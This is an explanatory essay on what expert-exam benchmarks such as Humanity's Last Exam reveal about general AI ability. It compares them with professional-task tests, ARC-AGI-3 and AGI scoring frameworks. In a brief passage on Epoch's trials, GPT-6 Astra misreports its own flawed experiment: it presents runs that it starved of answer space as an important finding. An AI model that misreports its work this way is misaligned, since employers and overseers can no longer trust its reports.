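A common factor can be useful whatever causes it. Psychologists still disagree about what produces the general factor in people, but it predicts school results and job performance. Similarly, the combined index of Ho and colleagues predicted a measure outside the benchmarks, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. The index explained 85% of the variation in this measure (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark. Both the index and task length have risen steadily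 over time, which makes a close fit easier to achieve.

### What the factor says about any one model

A correlation between chemistry and law scores across many models doesn't show that one mechanism inside a model handles both subjects. Engine quality and brake quality also correlate across cars, because expensive cars tend to have better versions of both, but the engine and brakes are separate parts, and repairing one doesn't improve the other.

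A missing correlation would also prove little about whether models have a general ability. Factor analysis detects only differences between models, so it could not find a reasoning mechanism that every model had and that worked equally well in all of them.

Experiments that change a single model are better evidence. When Huan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mathematical examples, its mathematics score rose by 22 points while its scores on other language tasks fell by 25. A single general ability can't explain both changes. Reinforcement learning on the same problems also improved science and coding, which would be odd if every ability were separate. The most likely explanation is that models have some widely shared skills, such as keeping track of a long argument, and many pieces of knowledge that each help with only a few questions.

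Burnell and colleagues found a similar split when they compared models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). The models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything, and developers can only raise or lower it. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things. The article leans slightly towards the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It also mentions how much developers spend on specialised training data, which they would hardly need if every improvement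 carried over. However, they might be buying the data because each purchase helps with many other tasks.

An unusual test that no model had been trained for could help show whether models have one general ability or many separate ones. If models' scores on it closely tracked their general performance on other tests, that would favour one general ability. But outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't tell which tests are unusual for it.

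The answer matters more for forecasts than for today's users, who benefit from a broad model either way. If models have many separate abilities, they can keep improving across the board as long as developers can afford the data and computing power for each new skill. Progress would then slow first on tasks that few customers will pay for.

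## What can be concluded from a high score, and what cannot?

A high HLE score is good evidence that a model can answer hard academic questions that have short answers. To conclude that the model is generally intelligent, one has to accept four claims:

1. The marking is right.
2. The questions represent expert academic knowledge.
3. Models answer them correctly because they have the abilities of an expert.
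4. Those abilities extend to other work.

Each claim depends on the ones before it. Someone who is 90% sure of each claim, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 66% (0.9⁴) sure of the conclusion. In practice, most of the doubt concerns the claim about other work.

### Evidence for and against each claim

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Result for HLE |
|---|---|---|
| The marking is right | Audits of the answer key | Experts dispute about 15% of answers |
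| The questions represent expert knowledge | Subject mix, rules for accepting questions | Broad, but 41% mathematics and no proofs or essays |
| Success reflects expert ability | Checks for contamination, scores on repaired or private questions | Probably true for most questions, but no published scores on private ones |
| The ability extends to other work | Tests with different kinds of task | Very uneven |

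Wrong answer keys are rarely a reason to distrust a high score, because they mostly lower scores.

The model check can also make a score look too low, because only about 19% of contributors' attempts got past it. Suppose a new model answers 60% of the questions that passed and 95% of those that didn't. On everything the contributors tried, it would score

0.19 × 60% + 0.81 × 95% ≈ 88%

This illustration is rough, since some attempts were revisions of the same question, but it shows that a score of 60% on HLE does not mean a model knows 60% of what experts know.

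Much of what experts know could not be included in the exam because it doesn't produce short answers that every expert in the field would accept. For example, a historian's main skill may be weighing unreliable documents against each other, and an engineer's may be choosing a design that is cheap to repair.

### What the exam's makers and its critics conclude

HLE's makers more or less accept the first three claims, but not the step to independent research or AGI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* explains that HLE consists of structured academic problems, while research is open-ended and often needs creativity. It says that a high score would not "alone" suggest such abilities, so a high score could still count as one piece of evidence among several. The makers also hope that HLE will speed up the move to tests of more open-ended abilities.

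"Humanity's Last Exam" slightly overstates what high accuracy would demonstrate when it includes "cutting-edge scientific knowledge". The exam's rules allowed questions about trivia and local customs, and a model could gain many points on those without knowing any recent science.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues object to the idea of a general benchmark, with ImageNet and GLUE as their main examples. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold odd collections, and the last door, marked "everything else", leads outside. They argue that any finite dataset reflects its makers' choices about what to include, so researchers should use it to test specific tasks and not to measure general progress.

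Pollsters can learn a lot about a country by asking a thousand people because they have a reasonable idea of who lives there and can choose people more or less at random. Nobody has a list of all intellectual tasks to draw from, and HLE's organisers used questions that volunteers sent them. HLE's margin of error therefore covers only the luck of drawing these questions rather than others of the same kind, and not the uncertainty in a model's general ability.

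Bean and colleagues don't rule out broad claims, but they want benchmark makers to support those claims with evidence of construct validity. For HLE, such evidence might be a study showing that models with higher scores also give scientists more useful help.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, doubt that success even reflects expert ability. Their example is the bar exam, which lawyers in many places must pass to practise. A good result suggests that a law graduate will be a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass is also useful in the job. A language model, however, may answer correctly without being able to counsel a nervous client or use judgement in an unclear case. Riemer and Peter conclude that for AI, the exam measures only performance on the exam.

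They are right that the link between exam results and job performance, which long experience has established for people, needs new evidence for models. But their conclusion is too strong, because models scored higher after Zhai and colleagues repaired the exam. Models also improved on many other tests over the same period.

There is more evidence for the doubt about the job itself. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page also lists results for the company's own test of legal work, which requires models to handle evidence and procedure. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 46.0%. It is unclear how practising lawyers would score, so this doesn't show that the model is a worse lawyer than most. But a user who relied on a bar exam result would probably have expected a higher score.

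### The case for broad exams

Broad exams are cheaper to run than tests of realistic work. In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional tasks released in June 2026, one run of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the public tasks cost about $2,400 and took more than 200 hours of computer time. Other tests of professional work need human experts to grade each result, which takes even longer.

Exam scores are also fairly easy to compare. A model that does a long task on a computer needs software, called a harness, that lets it run commands, open files and see the screen. The choice of harness can change the result a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 20.5% of the tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* with a harness called OpenClaw, but only 7.2% with OpenAI's own Codex. A model that takes HLE without tools doesn't need a harness, so differences between harnesses can't affect its score.

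Models with high exam scores tend to do well on other tests too, which makes an exam a useful first filter for someone choosing among dozens of models. But the exam can't replace the other tests, because a correlation across many models may not hold when a single model changes. For example, if a developer trains a model on thousands of HLE-style questions, its HLE score may rise while its other abilities stay the same.

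Artificial Analysis uses HLE-Diamond in a sensible way, as only one of the nine tests in its overall index.

### Are models that pass expert exams reliable on easy tasks?

A person who can solve HLE's question about the two moving tokens can almost certainly count the mugs on a table. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, released in November 2026, tests whether the same is true of models. One prompt shows several coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

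Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). *Humanity's First Exam* reports that the top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. On a stricter score, which measures how consistently a model succeeds across related prompts and repeated runs, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

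Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model gets 97% of single attempts right and its failures are unrelated, its chance of getting four in a row right is

0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5%

The reported average is a little lower, and four answers per family can't fully explain the results. A model that gets 4% of its answers wrong would have errors in at most 16% of families, even if every error were in a different family, so it would score at least 84%. The lowest of the five scored 80.5%. The stricter score must therefore require more than four right answers per family, which fits its emphasis on repeated runs.

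If, for example, a model had to answer all four prompts correctly on each of four runs, independent failures would leave a score of 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The real scores are much higher, so under this rule the errors would have to be concentrated in certain families. The models can solve these families, though not every time, since all five scored 100% when they got credit for succeeding at least once in several attempts.

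About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. More reasoning time helped models much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. HLE would hardly reveal this weakness. Only 14% of its questions include an image, so a model that could not process images at all could in principle score 86%.

The results probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Google DeepMind's researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions for "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd for such a capable model. HLE's organisers also selected questions that models failed, though they looked for hard ones, so neither exam shows how models do on a typical question.

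Human participants also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on the tasks that made it into the final exam, below the leading models' 96% to 98%. The human figure is for single tasks, and a person who got each one right 90.8% of the time, with unrelated failures, would get four in a row right only 68% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because someone who can read one neon sign can usually read the next. Still, the exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models.

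A model's failures are hard to predict from its successes. A model that answers expert anatomy questions may still count badly, so it is worth testing for basic skills that an employer would take for granted in a human anatomist. Small error rates also matter more in long jobs. If a job has 20 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, and nobody corrects mistakes along the way, the job succeeds only 54% of the time.

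### Can they do professional work?

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long professional tasks from projects that experts had completed. The name deliberately echoes HLE, but the tasks are very different. A model might have to design a circuit board, turn a company's annual report into structured financial data, or estimate how long lung cancer patients with a certain mutation survive. It works on a real computer for up to five hours and submits files.

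The benchmark has 1,490 tasks from 55 industries, and 152 of those tasks were public when the makers ran their main tests. Computer programs grade most of the results. Many tasks have a basic condition that the work must meet before anything else counts. For instance, if a cutting tool would crash into the workpiece, the model gets zero, however precise the rest of the design is.

GPT-5.5 with the Codex harness did best in these tests, fully completing 24.0% of the tasks. A few tasks belong to more than one of the groups below.

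| Group | Tasks | Fully completed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

The average score includes partial credit, so the gap between the last two columns reflects partly correct work. A client may be able to use such work, but someone has to find and fix its errors.

Models have improved quickly since then. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9% of the 122 public tasks in version 1.1, according to Snorkel AI, a company that helps fund the benchmark. Part of the rise from 24.0% may come from the change of tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page shows that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 38.2% of an earlier set of 147 tasks and 43.4% of the newer set. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 34.2% to 42.6%.

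The results for version 1.1 are a good test of whether HLE-Diamond scores carry over to other work. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond, but on version 1.1 each completed 53 of the 122 tasks. Each model used its own developer's harness, which may have helped one more than the other, and with so few tasks the margin of error is about nine points. Even so, anyone who knew only the HLE-Diamond scores would have expected Opus 5.5 to win easily.

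A model can also score very differently on two tests of the same kind of work. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 82% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a well-known test in which a model works by typing commands. It completed only 23.3% of the tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* that a model can do on a similar system. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower score to harder tasks that require longer sessions. Since scores on two tests of command-line work can differ this much, an exam of short questions is unlikely to predict either very precisely.

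Sun and colleagues also examined why Claude Opus 4.7 failed. In about three quarters of the cases, it had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach, which they attributed to a lack of specialist knowledge. This is a little surprising in a model that can answer many graduate-level questions. One explanation is that professionals rely on practical knowledge that exams rarely cover, such as which program to use for a job and what a customer expects. The agents often wrote a quick script when an expert would have opened specialised software.

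*Agents' Last Exam* has no human score to compare with the models' 46%. Every task comes from work that at least one expert finished, but this doesn't show how often another expert would get full marks from the same grading program in five hours.

The choice of industries is also disputed. The makers used a US government list of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026) call this a mistake, because they expect AI to matter far more in some industries than in others. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and cybersecurity. Their approach makes sense for tracking where AI will have the most impact. The wider list is better for judging how general a model is, since a general ability should also work in industries where nobody expects to make much money from AI.

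Most other tests of AI agents cover a narrow range of work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with US occupations and found that they concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management and legal work get much less attention, although people do much of it on computers. So a model that does well on both HLE and a typical agent benchmark may still have been tested mostly on technical problems.

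### What happened when Epoch AI tested models on its own work

Epoch AI tried models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

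A score of 65% on HLE means something very different from 65% on a test that grades reports against an employer's standards. Each right answer on HLE earns a point regardless of the others, but an employer sends back a report that meets only 65% of their standards. In one such report task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A short-answer exam can't detect this kind of mistake, because its makers have already designed the experiment and the question.

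Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those requiring judgement. They also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch had begun to automate that work. Removing tasks that models can do lowers the average, much as HLE's model check did. The 65% therefore understates how much of Epoch's work models can take over.

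In a later round, Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its general capabilities index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard. The tasks came from a single organisation, whose own staff set the standards. But they are tasks that someone is paid to do, and the leading models' results on dozens of benchmarks didn't show that these models would fall short.

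### Can a model do more than its score suggests?

In the tests described so far, models have done worse than an exam score might lead one to expect, but in mathematics they have done better. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

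Mathematicians had tried since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate. A proof appeared in November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

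Models were still missing many exam questions at the time. Claude Opus 5.5, which led HLE-Diamond in October, got about a third of the questions wrong, and Fable 5.2 later missed about a fifth. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI has not released the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has released, shows the same contrast. It scored 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems and 64% on HLE-Diamond.

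An exam score doesn't set an upper limit on what a model can do, partly because the total averages over subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of the original HLE, so a model that answered every mathematics question correctly and every other question wrongly would score 41%. That model might be able to help prove a famous theorem, which a model that got 41% in every subject probably couldn't do, even though their totals would be the same.

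Another reason is that research allows many attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof each time it tries, and a computer can check each attempt. After 300 unrelated attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

On an exam with one attempt per question, the same model would get a problem like this right only 1% of the time. In real research, attempts are rarely independent, because a model that lacks an important idea may fail every time. But the calculation explains why the same model can seem brilliant in mathematics and unreliable at work. A mathematician needs only one attempt to succeed and can discard the rest, while an accounting firm's client needs every entry to be right and has no program that can find the wrong ones.

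The Riemann proof is weaker evidence that models can do research on their own. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude contributed a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A less expert user might not have known where to look. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is better evidence, since an AI model produced that result itself.

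### Breadth and depth

HLE measures breadth, and even its hardest question takes far less work than a research project. The mathematical results of 2026 show great depth in one subject, where computers can check the answers. Together, these results do not show that models have the same depth in all hundred subjects. Training in mathematics improves a model's reasoning in science and code, as Huan and colleagues found, but it adds few facts about medicine, and even fewer about narrow topics such as hummingbird anatomy.

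The results weaken one common argument against general ability in models, that they only repeat what people have already written. Nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Whatever produced the new ideas may also work in other fields, though good ideas will be harder to tell from bad ones in fields without a reliable way to check answers.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, judged the generality of a model without relying on exams. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. After using Fable 5.2 for some time, he called it "almost" AGI. He still found areas in many tasks where it fell well behind people, but these gaps were no longer simple errors and were harder to describe. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other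 people, and most jobs as a whole, so someone with a stricter definition could agree with all his observations and still reject the label.

The gap between breadth and depth also matters to anyone who uses exam scores as a warning sign. A government might have decided in 2025 to wait until models got nearly every HLE question right before preparing for AI that can make major discoveries. It would still have been waiting when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out.

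## What would a better test of generality look like?

Researchers have proposed measures of generality that go beyond HLE's short-answer questions. Testers could give each of many abilities its own score, watch how a system learns an unfamiliar task, rate what each question demands, or grade a system's skill separately from the range of tasks it can do.

### Ten abilities, scored separately

Some of HLE's organisers also worked on a broader measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory extends Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence into a hierarchy, with a general factor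 at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch. They built ten domains from the rest and made each domain worth ten points out of 100.

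| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out the area of a shaded rectangle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
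| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

HLE mainly tests knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, which make up 30 of the 100 points. Even in these areas the level differs from HLE's, because the knowledge tasks cover what most educated people have had a chance to learn. A model could therefore gain 20 points on HLE without gaining any on this measure.

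The definition describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model using the best tests available at the time. Developers therefore have no single list of questions to train on, but two graders may give the same model different scores. In August 2026, the definition's web page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although newer models had come out.

A list of human abilities may also be unsuitable for machines. Lexin Zhou and colleagues, whose method rates the demands of questions, consider working memory and processing speed not very informative about AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework from March 2026, recommends measuring speed but leaves it out of its ten abilities because speed depends partly on a model's hardware and network connection.

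### Should a strength make up for a weakness?

Suppose one model scores 90% in every domain, while another scores 100% in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 90% | 0% |
| Each of the other nine domains | 90% | 100% |
| Ordinary average | 90% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 90% | 0% |

The two models have the same average, but Model B would have to learn a client's preferences again every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn that their total score can mislead, and they recommend publishing all ten domain scores.

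The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero brings the result to zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and as p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. The published total for GPT-5 is 57%, one point below Fourati's starting figure.

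This method has trouble with zeros. For every p of 0 or below, a single zero would make M(p) zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. His published results fit a value of one millionth of full marks. Model B's geometric mean is then

(0.000001)^(1/10) ≈ 25%

If he had used 1% of full marks instead, it would be 63%. Nobody can measure a model's memory precisely enough to choose between these values, so the exact scores mean little for any model with a zero.

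Whether strengths can compensate for a weakness depends on the job. Running a building project, unlike translating a letter, requires remembering what happened last week. Developers can partly make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it very long prompts or a file of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. Because an average hides these gaps, users need a profile of scores to judge which ones matter for their work.

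### Learning an unfamiliar game

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, has been building tests on that principle since 2019. In ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but requires more reasoning steps. People took about 30 seconds on a typical ARC-AGI-1 task and about five minutes on a typical ARC-AGI-2 task.

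Both tests had private questions, but developers could prepare for them. A model can generate puzzles in the same style, check its solutions automatically and train on millions of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suggests that this happened, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, correctly used the puzzles' numerical code for colours without having been given it.

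ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games rely on basic ideas such as gravity, symmetry and the difference between inside and outside, and they avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The Foundation published 25 games and kept private 110 harder ones, which it deliberately made different.

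A model scores well only if it learns with few moves:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, it gets 25% for the level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. A model can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the human figure, but the score for the whole game cannot exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they are worth 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total. A model that matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and gets no further would score

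(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%

The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can. It tried each candidate game on ten members of the public and required at least two of them to finish it. If only one person in five can solve a game, the chance that at least two out of ten will do so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 62%

Some of the games may therefore be too hard for most people, though many were solved by at least six of the ten. The formula's human action count also comes from a middling player among those who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but it based the estimate on the Foundation's own records.

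### Why did the scores rise so fast?

No leading model scored above 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. By December, the best had passed 80% on the standard setup.

| Period | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
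| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September scores, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports those for the last two models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had given Fable 5.2's score as 79% in November.

The setup partly explains the low early scores. After each move, the software that connected GPT-5.6 Sol to the games deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. When the list grew too long, the software also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

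In spring, the Foundation had studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It attributed the models' scores, which were below 1%, to flaws in their reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI's experiment suggests that forgetting may have contributed to such failures. The Foundation defended the standard setup as a fair way to compare models from different companies, The Decoder reported.

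GPT-6 Astra's results show how much memory matters in these games. It scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" on an adapted setup that preserved its earlier working between moves, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard setup. The standard setup shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the adapted one shows what a customer can get from the model. The Foundation now publishes results from both setups.

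But models also improved a great deal under unchanged conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%. News reports, including TNW's own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, though the two scores came from different setups.

The scoring rule makes such a jump look more sudden than it is. A model that finishes every level with four times as many actions as people scores (1/4)², or about 6%. If it becomes four times as efficient, it scores 100%. A model that needs more than five times as many actions on a level scores zero on that level, because testers stop the run to save money. Once a model could solve a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected that it might need many more actions. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than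 the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. Nothing published settles this, but results from the Foundation's own contests show how well a system built for these tests can do. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using software that runs offline. The winner on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%. Fourati cited GPT-5's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2 to support his low estimate of its generality, but by the same reasoning the winning entry on that test would be close to AGI.

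If GPT-6 Astra had become much better at learning in general, its scores on other tests should have risen too. At launch, it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as the model it replaced, according to TNW. That index mostly covers familiar kinds of work, such as coding, so a real gain in learning could fail to show up in it. Still, the improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is probably fairly specific to tasks like these games, since the average on other tests didn't change.

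The games exposed a real weakness, and developers fixed most of it within eight months. It was probably not the main thing that separated models from general intelligence. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", since the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more complex and open-ended. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. It can keep finding weaknesses by replacing each test as models master it, but the series cannot show how many are left.

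### Rating what each question demands

A model's average score does little to predict whether it will answer a particular question correctly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. If one problem is very easy and another very hard, 79.8% is a poor estimate of the model's chance of solving either.

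Their method rates every question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand). Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people know. Five cover knowledge of fields such as the natural and social sciences. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it requires. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

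In a classic puzzle about false beliefs, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. On HLE, the hummingbird question would presumably rate high for knowledge of natural science and low for logic, while the question about the two moving tokens would need much more logic.

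The scale for the amount of work shows when a question has been made harder just by adding more steps, which is a common trick. If a question contains ten simple additions and counts only when all ten are right, a model that gets each addition right 97% of the time will pass it only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), even though the question requires no better arithmetic than a single addition.

Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the scales to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. They plotted how often each of 15 models succeeded at each level of demand. One way to measure a model's ability from its curve is to find the level at which it succeeds half the time, much as in item response theory. Unlike the abilities in the Epoch Capabilities Index, abilities measured this way don't depend on which other models took the test.

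The profile can also explain failures. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in natural science. It should usually answer a question that demands level 3 reasoning and level 1 science, and usually miss one that demands level 1 reasoning and level 4 science, because it lacks the knowledge. To make finer predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the ratings and the model's past results. It predicted success on individual questions better than two alternatives, one that used numerical summaries of the questions' text and one that used a fine-tuned language model. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks left out of its training. These are the hardest cases to predict and the most useful, since employers mostly want to know how a model will do on work nobody has tested.

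The profiles fit the training experiments by Huan and colleagues quite well. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while models that reason at length did better in logic, mathematics, abstraction and understanding people. Zhou and colleagues also found that many benchmarks require abilities their makers did not intend to test, or lack questions at some levels of difficulty.

The accuracy of the ratings depends on the rater. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the scales to pick small sets of test questions that are cheap to run, describes GPT-4o as the rater. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with human ones, but it scored 2.7% on HLE. It can probably identify a question that requires specialist knowledge of anatomy, but it may miss a difficult step in a proof it cannot follow.

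The knowledge scales are also coarse. A model with a high rating in natural science may still be unable to answer questions about hummingbird tendons, so the method should predict performance less well on questions about rare facts than on reasoning questions. Because the questions and answer keys come from existing benchmarks, any wrong answers carry over, and the questions hardly test whether a model can learn something new.

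### Grading performance and breadth

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, grades how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. The idea resembles the levels of automation for self-driving cars. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for the upper levels:

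| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 2, Competent | Median of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all people |

Level 0 means no AI, and level 1 is Emerging, followed by Competent. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, which only plays Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. A general system must reach its level's threshold on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

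The phrase "most tasks" is vague. Suppose a model beats 90% of skilled adults on six out of ten tasks but only 30% of them on the other four. The model is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but not even Competent if it means at least eight out of ten. The result also depends on which ten tasks the tester chose, since the framework has no official list.

Aguilera Briones adds that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing the benchmarks, which leaves both to a company that builds the systems being assessed. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the framework classifies systems only as narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of breadth instead. Under their proposal, a model that can do half of all office work would no longer be in the same category as a chess program.

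The levels framework has also been slow to produce conclusions. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even its 2025 update classed the best systems as Emerging AGI.

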